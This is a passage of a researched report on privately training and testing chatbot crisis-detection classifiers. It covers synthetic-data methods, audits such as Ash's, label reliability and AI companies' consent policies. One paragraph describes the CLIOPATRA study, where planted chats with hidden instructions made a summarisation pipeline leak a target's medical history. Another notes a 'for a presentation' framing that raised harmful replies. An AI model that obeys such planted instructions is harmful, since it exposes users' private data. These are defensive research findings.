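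The private conversations influence the result only through the noisy counts. The nurse's message might vote for a candidate about someone who has rehomed a cat and sorted out their paperwork, but only if the prompts have produced one. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide written mostly by Google researchers, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone can write good prompts for data that nobody is allowed to read. They also expect the method to do badly on subjects missing from the language model's training data.

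The table summarises their comparison of the three methods.

| | DP fine-tuning | Private prediction | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private texts needed | Preferably more than 10,000; not recommended below 5,000 | About 1,000 for every 25 artificial texts of 200 tokens, at ε = 10 | Can work with fewer than 1,000 |
| Access to the model | Its parameters | Its probabilities for the next word | Only the text it writes |
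| Computing | Expensive training, then cheap generation | One run per prompt for every text | Many rounds of rewriting |
| Amount of output | Unlimited, with diminishing returns | Limited by ε | In practice, no more texts than the private set contains |

A developer with 2,000 positive examples has too few for fine-tuning and would get only about 50 texts from private prediction, so Private Evolution is the remaining option. A large chatbot company could collect tens of thousands of positive examples and use fine-tuning. According to the guide, fine-tuning almost always gives the best text when there is enough data and computing power.

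These thresholds are rough. Bie and Syed tested two of the methods on 1,000 news articles. They gave 16 artificial examples to GPT-3, then asked it to sort real articles by topic. It was right 80.1% of the time with examples from private prediction and 68.1% with examples from DP fine-tuning at the same privacy level. With much more data, fine-tuning did better.

### Why rare kinds of conversation vanish

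If Private Evolution adds noise with standard deviation 10 to each candidate's vote count, and each conversation has one vote per round, ten rounds give an ε of about 1.2 at δ = 0.00001. A candidate that plainly states suicidal intent and gets 300 votes will almost certainly have a noisy count between 270 and 330, so it survives.

Suppose that three conversations vote for a candidate about someone who gives away a pet before an anniversary. Its noisy count will usually be between −17 and 23. A candidate with no votes will usually get a count between −20 and 20, and will beat the one with three votes about 42% of the time. In a pool with 1,000 candidates that have no votes, about 23 would score above 20 by chance, while the candidate with three votes has less than a 5% chance of scoring that high. It will probably be dropped in the first round, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back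 because they only produce variations of the winners.

Cutting the noise to a standard deviation of 1 would let three votes have a noticeable effect, but it would raise ε to about 18. A crisis charity with fifty transcripts has the same problem with all its conversations, because if the votes are spread over a dozen candidates, none will stand out clearly from noise with a standard deviation of 10.

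The other two methods lose rare cases too. In DP fine-tuning, the noise hides a pattern that only one or two conversations show, as it does when a developer trains a classifier with DP-SGD. In private prediction, one prompt in a thousand can't make "boat" the chosen word if the other 999 make it unlikely.

*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) probably shows this effect. The study generated synthetic versions of 1,268 European court cases and used them to train a classifier to identify the country each case came from. Adding DP at ε = 8 lowered accuracy only from 99% to 95%, but F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.54. This would be expected if the classifier still recognised the common countries but rarely recognised the others.

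Developers can group similar candidates and add up their votes before adding the noise, which preserves some patterns that would otherwise be lost. If forty people who are putting their affairs in order split their votes among a dozen candidates, each candidate may have too few votes to be kept, but a group with all forty votes probably will be kept. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this as a way to choose the best texts from an existing synthetic set. Choosing uses the private conversations again, so it needs its own share of the privacy budget, for example ε = 9 for fine-tuning and ε = 1 for choosing.

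*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deliberately leaves out rare texts. Differential privacy allows an artificial text to resemble a rare private one, as long as the same output would have been nearly as likely without the private text. Bao and colleagues think users may still object, so they designed their method to avoid producing anything similar to a text with few close neighbours. It groups texts by meaning, drops the small groups, adds noise to the average embedding of each large one and turns these averages back into text. The nurse would be less likely to come across something close to her own story, but the training data would lose the veiled messages the classifier most needs.

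### Google's classifier for phones

*Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, May 2024) describes Google's use of DP synthetic text to train a safety classifier. The classifier detects inappropriate replies from a language model that runs on phones. Google needed examples of unsafe content to train the classifier, but did not want its outputs to reveal anything about the users whose data supplied those examples.

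The team fine-tuned a language model on the real unsafe content with DP-SGD, used it to write synthetic examples, and trained the classifier on those. They could then filter the synthetic examples, alter them and mix them with others to improve the classifier.

Kurakin and Ponomareva report neither ε nor accuracy for this classifier. They also tested the method on public film reviews, business reviews and news articles, which they treated as private. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways: training all of its parameters, training about 20 million with LoRA, and training about 41,000. Classifiers trained on text generated by the LoRA version performed best. Training fewer parameters limits the damage from DP-SGD's noise, but the model couldn't learn enough with only 41,000.

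In many of these tests, a classifier trained on the artificial text was more accurate than one trained on the real text with DP-SGD. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that this is because the generator added knowledge from its public training data. If so, the advantage may shrink when the developer builds the classifier from a pre-trained model as large as the generator.

Google trusted the method enough to use it for a real safety classifier, but this is weaker evidence that it would work for crisis detection. Telling a good review from a bad one is easy, and the classes in these tests were not rare. An inappropriate reply also usually contains the offending words, whereas the nurse's message does not.

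### Results on medical text

Since 2024, researchers have made the methods more efficient. InvisibleInk, a form of private prediction that Ponomareva and colleagues discuss, limits only how far the private prompts can move a word's score from a public model's prediction. This range is narrower, so the method uses less of the privacy budget and needs fewer prompts at a time.

Another Google method, CTCL, makes DP fine-tuning practical for small developers by using a generator with only 140 million parameters (Wu, 2025, *Beyond billion-parameter burdens*). CTCL sorts the private texts into about 1,000 topics taken from Wikipedia and adds noise to the count for each topic. It then fine-tunes the generator with DP to write texts from a topic's ten keywords, and generates texts for each topic in proportion to its noisy count.

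On several kinds of text, including chatbot conversations, models trained on CTCL's output predicted the next word better than models trained on Private Evolution's output. Private Evolution also stopped improving at about 10,000 artificial texts, and a larger ε did not help. But predicting words is a different task from detecting danger. Wikipedia topics describe what a text is about, so CTCL might file the nurse's message under nursing or dogs.

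*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also generates text from noisy averages of embeddings. It uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step, the method keeps the words that bring the text closer to the target embedding and blanks out some of the others. It beat both Private Evolution and DP fine-tuning on two datasets. Averages of large groups will probably still miss rare cases.

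The tests have also become harder, and the results are much less encouraging than those on reviews. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four DP methods on nine datasets from medicine, finance and law. Two are fairly close to crisis conversations in sensitivity: 5,102 short posts by patients about the side effects of antidepressants, and 4,971 hospital discharge summaries. The researchers trained classifiers on the artificial versions and tested them on real text. The table shows F1 for one classifier per dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter generator.

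| Training data | Patients' posts | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned generator, no DP | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DP fine-tuning, ε = 4 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| DP fine-tuning, ε = 1 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Private Evolution, ε = 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Private Evolution, ε = 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 0.42 | 0.53 |

On the patients' posts, DP fine-tuning was hardly better than guessing. Private Evolution at ε = 4 closed about half the gap between guessing and real text. Its advantage fits the guide's advice for datasets of this size, but no method was best everywhere. Under DP, larger generators did not reliably help, and a larger ε often made no difference. The latter suggests that these methods fail to use all the information the guarantee would allow.

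Ramesh and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign the ten most common diagnosis codes to hospital notes. F1 was 0.67 with real notes, 0.61 with artificial notes made without DP and 0.40 with artificial notes made with DP at ε = 8. The classifier trained on DP notes also had the largest differences in error rates between patients of different races.

None of these datasets contains conversations with people in crisis, and the generators in SynBench had at most 8 billion parameters. Private Evolution can use a much stronger model because it needs only the model's output text. That may help, but newer models are not always better generators. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) ran Private Evolution without DP on Reddit posts about financial hardship. Models trained on the synthetic posts correctly predicted 31.7% of the next words in real posts when GPT-3.5 was the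 generator and 19.9% when it was GPT-4o-mini.

### What a developer can do with the text

Once the artificial conversations exist, any use of them that doesn't go back to the real ones leaves ε unchanged. A clinician can read them, correct their labels and delete the poor ones. The developer can keep the artificial conversations for years, train many classifiers on them or let other laboratories download them. Direct DP training allows none of this, because the real conversations stay private and the guarantee covers only the finished classifier.

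The text is also safer to release than the generator, because an attacker can send the generator prompts designed to draw out its training data, but can only read the text. After generating the text, the developer can restrict access to the generator or delete it.

The developer still has to find the real positive examples first, because a generator trained on all of a company's traffic would write about suicidal thoughts as rarely as users do.

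Private Evolution might at least shorten the time a company keeps the real positives. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that each private text can be used for voting as soon as it arrives and then discarded, though they know of no one who has tried this for text. The company would then never build up a file of sensitive conversations.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a guarantee for each user protects information less when several users mention it. If the boat had twenty people aboard and forty of their relatives told the chatbot about the accident, it could appear in the synthetic text and identify the town. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend counting a conversation with several participants towards each of them. But they consider it unrealistic for now to guarantee protection for each secret regardless of how many people mention it, because software would have to recognise what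 counts as a secret.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the generator's earlier training data, which may include some of the same text. Sun and colleagues found about 9.5% of the patients' posts in a public collection that resembles their generators' training data, even though researchers have to sign an agreement to get the dataset of posts. Someone who posts a story on a public forum and then tells it to a chatbot could be exposed through the forum post at any ε.

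This overlap can make the methods look better than they are. Datasets with more overlap tended to produce more realistic synthetic text, and Private Evolution's good result on the patients' posts may be partly due to it. In a controlled test on medical abstracts, classifiers improved by up to 3.4% as the share of texts the generator had already been trained on increased. Private chats should overlap less with public data, so a developer may get worse results than published tests suggest.

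Sun and colleagues also attacked the artificial text, choosing unusual records as targets. At some error rates, the attack on Private Evolution at ε = 0.5 identified more members than the guarantee should allow. This could be due to overlap with public data, or to chance, since each estimate came from only 100 artificial datasets. On the patients' posts, one AUC was 0.58 at ε = 0.5 but 0.39 at ε = 4, which is worse than guessing, so chance clearly played a large part. The result is a good reason to run such an attack before releasing anything, but it doesn't show that the mathematics behind the guarantee failed.

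Some methods apply differential privacy to only one step. Ma and Rajtmajer's own method masks obvious identifiers in a private post, has a model write several abstracted versions, and uses noisy scores to choose one. Another model then writes variations on it. The formal guarantee covers only the choice. If every version of the nurse's message says that a night-shift worker lost her brother at sea, adding noise to the choice can't hide that. Ma and Rajtmajer's attacks on the results did no better than chance, so the method may protect people in practice, but its ε doesn't apply to the released text. Sun and colleagues exclude such one-to-one rewriting from their benchmark because it either breaks the guarantee or needs far more noise.

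Length is a practical limit. Most research on DP text generation has produced passages of at most a few hundred tokens, which tend to be shorter than the originals. That is long enough for the nurse's message, but not for the month of conversations in which Allan Brooks became deluded.

Synthetic conversations can also end up with labels that don't match their text. A generator asked for indirect signs of suicide may write about ordinary grief, especially when noise has blurred the difference between the two. In Private Evolution, each rewrite can soften a detail such as "After Friday nobody will have to cover for me", and a private message may still vote for the softened version because the subject is the same. Ramesh and colleagues' toolkit lets another model relabel the text, but that model may miss the same indirect signs. Clinicians can relabel the synthetic text without any further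 loss of privacy, and the developer should have them do so before training a classifier on it.

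## How can a classifier be tested when the test conversations are sensitive too?

A developer may be able to train a classifier on invented or synthetic conversations, but a convincing test needs real ones. Verily's crisis filter, for example, raised far more false alarms on messages that people had written than on simulated ones. A good test will show if unrealistic training conversations have made the classifier perform badly, but if the test conversations are unrealistic, the developer may not find out until the classifier has missed people in danger.

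A test set in which half the messages show a crisis can measure recall if those messages are typical, but the harmless half seldom covers the full range of messages that joking, grieving and exhausted people send to a chatbot. The most trustworthy test is a random sample of real messages, in which true cases are as rare as in everyday use.

### How many messages a test needs

If a classifier had a true miss rate of 1%, its chance of catching all of 300 true cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer whose classifier catches all 300 can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. If a classifier misses none of n true cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. MindGuard's test set had about 42 unsafe messages, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a miss rate of 7%.

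A classifier that caught 285 of the 300 would have a measured recall of 95%, and its real recall would probably be between 92% and 97%.

At a base rate of 0.05%, finding 300 cases means screening about 600,000 messages, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten seconds each. Psychosis or mania has a base rate of 0.01%, so finding 300 cases means screening 3 million. Counting false alarms takes much less work, because labellers need to read only the messages the classifier flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 600,000 messages produce about 600 false alarms.

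### Sampling by score

Pinterest has a similar problem with posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the company samples posts based on how many people saw them and the risk score an existing classifier gives them. A post that was twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much in the estimate, which corrects for the uneven sampling. A small minimum weight gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

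If a crisis classifier's scores worked equally well, labellers could find 300 cases in 55,000 to 100,000 messages. But most would be cases the classifier already recognises, as when collecting training data.

The classifier in the earlier example has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million messages, it catches 475 true cases and misses 25, which are among the 989,530 unflagged messages. If labellers read 10,000 of the unflagged messages at random, they will most likely find no missed cases. Even then, up to 0.03% of unflagged messages, or about 297, could be true cases, so recall could be as low as 62%. If the labellers find one missed case, they would estimate that the classifier missed 99 in total and that its recall is 83%.

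Better sampling can reduce this uncertainty. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides a classifier's decisions into groups and samples from every group, favouring the decisions within each that look most likely to be wrong. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate of the error rate about as precise as 900 randomly chosen labels would. On a breast-cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better than random.

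The method can fail when the scores are wrong. If the classifier mistakes the nurse's message for a simple complaint about her rota, it will give the message a low score, and labellers will rarely see it. Leaving out low-scoring messages altogether is worse. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how this can happen by accident when a platform reviews the highest-scoring videos first and never gets to the rest. A developer can look for missed cases with a second classifier that works differently, or with a list of indirect signs drawn up by clinicians, but only a random sample also covers signs that nobody has thought of.

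### The Ash audit

The most detailed public test on real conversations involves Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 de-identified conversations from users who had opted in to research. A review board at New York University approved the study.

Ash's chatbot can recommend a crisis service, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. The audit counted a failure only when a conversation contained a risk of suicide or self-injury and neither the chatbot nor the classifier offered help.

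A language model acting as a judge read every conversation four times. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by comparing its decisions with psychologists' ratings. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
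| Readings, out of four, in which the judge had to see a risk | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Neither layer offered crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. One user typed only the letters "SH" in the last message of a session. Another promised the chatbot they would contact someone but did not get a helpline number. In the third case, the chatbot talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis service, and the user later thanked it.

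Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 divided by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800, which leaves at most 536 true cases and a failure rate of at least 0.56%. The rate would be higher if some of the 456 conversations that the classifier detected were false alarms. The paper also gives a rate of 0.015% of all conversations, which is low mostly because few conversations involve a risk.

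The classifier performed much worse on its own, missing 80 of at most 536 true cases. Its recall on the conversations that the judge flagged was therefore no higher than about 85%. The chatbot made up for 77 of the 80 misses. For example, one user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. These results suggest that two different layers can protect people much better than one.

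Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, so the audit can't count cases that both the judge and the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their rate a lower bound. If psychologists had read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and found no risk, the rest could still have contained up to about 58 true cases. Under the stricter rule in December, the psychologists also didn't see conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice.

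The judge's instructions cause some of the omissions. They tell it not to flag "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" when the user seems upset about a situation and expresses no wish to die. They also treat an explicit denial of intent as strongly reassuring, although some people in danger deny intent. The judge might well have flagged the nurse, however, because the instructions list giving away possessions as a direct sign of suicide risk.

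Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI. The paper prints the judge's instructions and describes each failure, so readers can criticise its choices, but an outsider could check the counts only by rerunning the audit on the same conversations. The audit also didn't measure how often the banner appeared for people who were not at risk.

The researchers also ran four published test sets and concluded that failures were far more common on them than in real use. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, and 10% of the time after the tester added "This is for a presentation." These tests used the chatbot without the classifier and counted harmful answers to provocative requests, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. The difference in failure rates therefore can't be used to measure how much benchmarks exaggerate danger. On two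 other test sets, Ash and the GPT-5 models all scored close to 100%, so those tests were of little use for comparing the systems.

### Difficult tests and live traffic

OpenAI deals with this gap by measuring in two ways. Its offline tests use conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It separately estimates how the chatbot behaves in production. The results can differ considerably. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 handled 92% of difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems as intended, up from 27%. That is an 89% reduction in bad replies on the test, but the estimated reduction in live traffic was 65%.

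These figures describe the chatbot's replies, but a classifier also needs both kinds of test. The difficult set shows whether a new version handles veiled or ambiguous messages better, and the live sample shows how often the classifier is wrong in practice. But a company has to find the relevant live conversations before it can assess them. If it uses a classifier to find them, the live estimate leaves out the people the classifier misses.

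Anthropic tests Claude with invented messages, longer invented scenarios, and real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users shared through the Feedback button. For the real conversations, it gives a new model the first part of an exchange with an older Claude model and has it continue. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic says this measures whether a model can recover a conversation that is already going badly, rather than how it would respond from the start.

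Conversations that users send as feedback would also be useful for testing a classifier, since the users chose to share them (though that may not amount to permission). But they can't be used to estimate the classifier's miss rate for all users. Someone who is about to harm themselves probably won't stop to rate a reply, and people who do send feedback may have had unusually good or bad conversations.

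### When the labels are uncertain

A measured miss rate also depends on who decides what counts as a true case. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. If every reply has a correct yes-or-no label, and two clinicians are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, that level of agreement would mean each is right about 82–87% of the time. A perfect classifier would then appear to be only about 82–87% accurate when compared with one clinician's labels.

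High agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common. If two people each label a random 5% of messages as dangerous, they will agree on about 90% of messages without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and a score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and human experts agreed on 78–87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

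Clinicians sometimes disagree because their priorities differ, not because one of them has made a mistake. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented prompts. Reliability between the raters ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.4. It was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Averaging their scores could produce a compromise that none of them would accept.

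Clinicians may agree more about whether a message shows risk than about how to reply to it. The Ash psychologists agreed on 97% of the conversations they read. Narrow questions also help raters agree. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed an earlier set of ratings and found a kappa of 0.82 for whether a reply named a specific source of help, and 0.64 for whether it directly recognised the risk. A developer could ask whether a message mentions a deadline or a parting gift before asking whether the person is in danger. Reporting recall separately for unanimous and disputed cases would be more honest than deleting the disputed ones, because deleting them makes any classifier look better.

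If a language model labels the test messages, people don't have to read them, but even a low false-positive rate can make the results misleading when true cases are rare. Suppose a model labels a million messages, of which 500 are true cases. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will label 450 true cases and about 1,000 harmless messages as positive. A classifier that caught 95% of those 450 and correctly ignored the 1,000 would appear to have a recall of about 30%.

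Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for the base rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate. In the example, the measured rate is 0.145% and the correction recovers the true rate of 0.05%. But if the developer estimates f as 0.09% when it is actually 0.1%, the corrected rate is about a fifth too high. People still have to check some of the labels to estimate f well enough.

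An audit that sends clinicians only what a model flags will never find the risks it misses, which makes those errors harder to correct. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o rated chatbot replies for potential harm. In 4.5% of comparisons with a clinician's rating, it underestimated a risk that the clinician considered high.

### Measuring without reading the conversations

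Aggregate summaries can show a developer what kinds of conversations a classifier flags without showing anyone the text. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Another model writes a short description of each remaining group, and a final check looks for private information. If a large group of flagged conversations were about grieving for a pet, the developer would know what to fix.

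However, the summaries can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that group descriptions tend to overstate problems and can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. Removing small groups would also remove rare kinds of missed cases.

These protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with planted conversations that resembled a target's medical chat and contained hidden instructions to repeat its details. They planted slightly too few chats to form a group alone, so a group appeared only if the target's chat joined them. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial target chats, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic considers the attack impractical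 on live traffic, because the planted chats would have to survive random sampling from a very large number of conversations. The attacker also needs to see the summaries, so a company that keeps them internal runs much less risk.

Later systems add differential privacy. Google's *Urania* (2025) guarantees privacy for the whole process. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and selects keywords, and a language model then writes the summaries (Knop and Liu, 2025, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*). *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) likewise has the model describe only what the system has already released under a privacy guarantee. Whatever the model writes, it can't leak more than the guarantee allows, but the noise makes small groups even harder to see.

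Error rates suit differential privacy much better than summaries do, because they need only a few counts. Suppose each of 300 true cases comes from a different user, and the classifier caught 285 and missed 15. Each user affects only one of the two counts, so adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to both gives ε = 1. The released number of misses would usually be between 13 and 17. The number of misses varies more because of which 300 cases happened to be sampled, with a standard deviation of almost 4. But if only five of the cases were in Welsh and the classifier missed one, the noise would hide the result for Welsh.

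Google has already built most of what such a test would need. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Google's Recorder app in which phones encrypt transcripts and send them to sealed processors. There, a language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy counts come out, with ε = 1 for each user. The language model can also grade another model's output, so the same design could count a classifier's errors. Because nobody could read the transcripts to check the grades, the developer would have to test the grader separately on conversations that people are allowed to read.

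### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders who can't see a company's conversations have to test with conversations they act out themselves. Judd and colleagues had 43 US therapists and trainees play clients with growing signs of suicide risk in conversations with an openly released model, OLMo-2-32b. The model became less likely to invite further discussion as the signs accumulated. Such a test can reveal a fault without the company's cooperation, but not how often real users encounter it.

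In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR study real usage. Each group wrote questions for Anthropic Insights to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received only aggregate results, which Anthropic's staff checked first, and were free to publish unfavourable findings. None of the studies tested a safety classifier, but a similar arrangement could. An outside clinician could write the definition of risk and the judge's instructions, and the company could apply them and release the counts.

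Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that researchers in the pilot first tried their questions on the public WildChat conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, and the mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. A safer way to test a crisis classifier would be to let a few approved clinicians read a random sample in a secure research room and take away only the error counts.

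### People the tests leave out

An overall recall of 95% can hide much lower recall for a small group. To put an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate in one language, a tester needs about 300 true cases in that language. If that language accounts for 1% of messages and has the same base rate, a random sample of all traffic would have to include 60 million messages. Sampling the language separately reduces this to 600,000, but the tester needs clinicians who speak it. A model judge can't fully replace them because it may misread the same dialects and idioms that the classifier does.

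Privacy rules also exclude some people from the test data. The Ash audit covered only users who had opted in, and Stamatis and colleagues caution that results could differ for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care and for people with acute psychosis, mania or severe substance abuse. Anthropic's pilot left out business and API customers, so it did not cover people who talk to Claude through another company's app. Claude.ai is restricted to adults, which makes its conversations a poor test for a classifier meant to protect teenagers.

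## What can users meaningfully consent to?

Requiring permission is one reason some people are missing from the data. The Ash audit, for example, could include only users who had opted in to research. Dropping this requirement would include the others, but it would also mean using their most private conversations without asking. The nurse who wrote about her rota and her dog was not thinking about training data, and she may never have opened the settings menu.

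Developers can get permission, or do without it, in several ways, and most large companies combine a few of them.

| Arrangement | Who ends up in the data | Who is missing | What the person is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | People who accept an invitation or look for the setting | Most users, probably including many who are ashamed or afraid | The general purpose, usually long before any crisis |
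| Opt-out | Everyone who leaves the setting alone | People who worry about privacy and find the setting | The same, in a notice that many dismiss |
| Safety exception | Anyone whose chat a classifier flags, whatever their setting | People the classifier misses | A clause in the privacy policy |
| Feedback as permission | People who rate a reply | People too distressed or absorbed to rate anything | A short notice next to the button |
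| Later donation of a chat log | Survivors who want others to learn from what happened, and some bereaved families | People who want to forget, and those whose families can't open the account | Potentially everything, including who will read it |
| Consent to one study | Volunteers who meet the study's criteria | People in acute danger, whom many studies exclude | The study's purpose and risks |
| Decision by a panel or trustee | Everyone in the group, unless people can object | Those who object, if the panel allows it | Often only a public notice |

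Developers can't easily predict how users who refuse consent differ from those who give it. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that compared patients who let researchers use their medical records with patients who refused. The two groups often differed, but not in a consistent direction, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

The effect on a safety classifier could be large. Suppose a fifth of people in crisis allow training on their chats, and the resulting classifier has 95% recall for this group but 70% for the rest. Its recall across everyone in crisis is 75%, but the developer will measure 95% if the test set also contains only people who gave permission.

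Feedback is the easiest of these permissions to give by accident. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Someone who clicks thumbs-down because one reply was cold may not realize they have also shared the hour of personal disclosures before it.

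People who donate their chat logs have the most time to decide. Allan Brooks gave permission for an analysis of his transcripts after he had recovered from his delusions and knew how the episode had ended. But a classifier trained only on donated logs would learn mostly from people who recovered and were willing to talk about it.

### How Anthropic changed its default

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* allowed training only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if the conversation was flagged for trust and safety review. The exception for flagged conversations therefore predates the opt-out.

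In August 2025, Anthropic announced a setting that lets it train on users' chats. One reason it gave, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), was that the data would make its harm-detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. If users allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to accept or decline by 8 October to keep using Claude.

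Anthropic called this a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, since users had to click something but the easiest click allowed training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* reports that the pop-up had a big blue "Accept" button and a smaller toggle for refusing.

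Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under its safety exception, even if a user opts out, Anthropic will use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. The exception is unchanged from the January version, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

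That last purpose could cover much more than training a classifier. Anthropic's help pages give the example of training models for its Safeguards team, but the earlier policy also allowed flagged text to train "internal generative models". A user who reads only the help pages could reasonably expect a narrower use than the policy permits.

### Is a crisis a "violation"?

Anthropic's terms attach different consequences to different kinds of flag. *How long do you store my data?* applies the longer retention described earlier (up to two years for text and seven for scores) to chats flagged "as violating our Usage Policy". The exception for training applies to chats flagged "for safety review", a broader phrase.

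Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to promote, facilitate or glamorise suicide or self-harm, for example by soliciting methods. It does not list saying that one wants to die, so the nurse has not broken the rules and the two-year period shouldn't apply to her. But a person who asks which pills would be lethal has solicited a method, at least on a literal reading. People who ask this may be in the most danger, and their words could also stay on file the longest.

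The training exception probably applies to the nurse if her conversation triggers the classifier. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* applies the exception whenever "our safety classifiers flag your conversations", and the system that triggers the helpline banner is such a classifier. Anthropic has not said whether a banner alone counts as a flag for safety review. It should clarify this because the banner has a wide reach. Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, detection also covers people who ask how to help someone else and people working on fiction with these themes.

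Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells people who see the banner that a separate system produced it, that using the resources has no consequences for their account, and that helplines don't receive the conversation. A frightened person should hear these things first, but the page doesn't mention training, so a user who had opted out would have to find the exception elsewhere.

### OpenAI and Google

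OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows training if the training setting is on or the user gives feedback, and lists no exception for flagged chats. Under the written policies, the nurse has more control at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

That may not keep her words out of every safety model. OpenAI also reserves the right to monitor content to prevent misuse and harm, and to use de-identified data for research and to improve its services. Either provision could cover building a classifier. Opting out of training doesn't stop staff from reading a flagged chat to investigate abuse, and OpenAI may keep content longer if it bans the content or the account for breaking its rules. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, like Anthropic's page, reassures users that helplines can't see their chats but doesn't mention training.

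According to Google's help pages for its Gemini chatbot in 2025, human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google kept those chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. Users could turn off the activity setting to keep new chats out of training, but Google still stored those chats for up to 72 hours and could use them to keep the service safe. A user who regretted a conversation had no way of knowing whether a reviewer had already picked it.

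### Should there be a safety exception?

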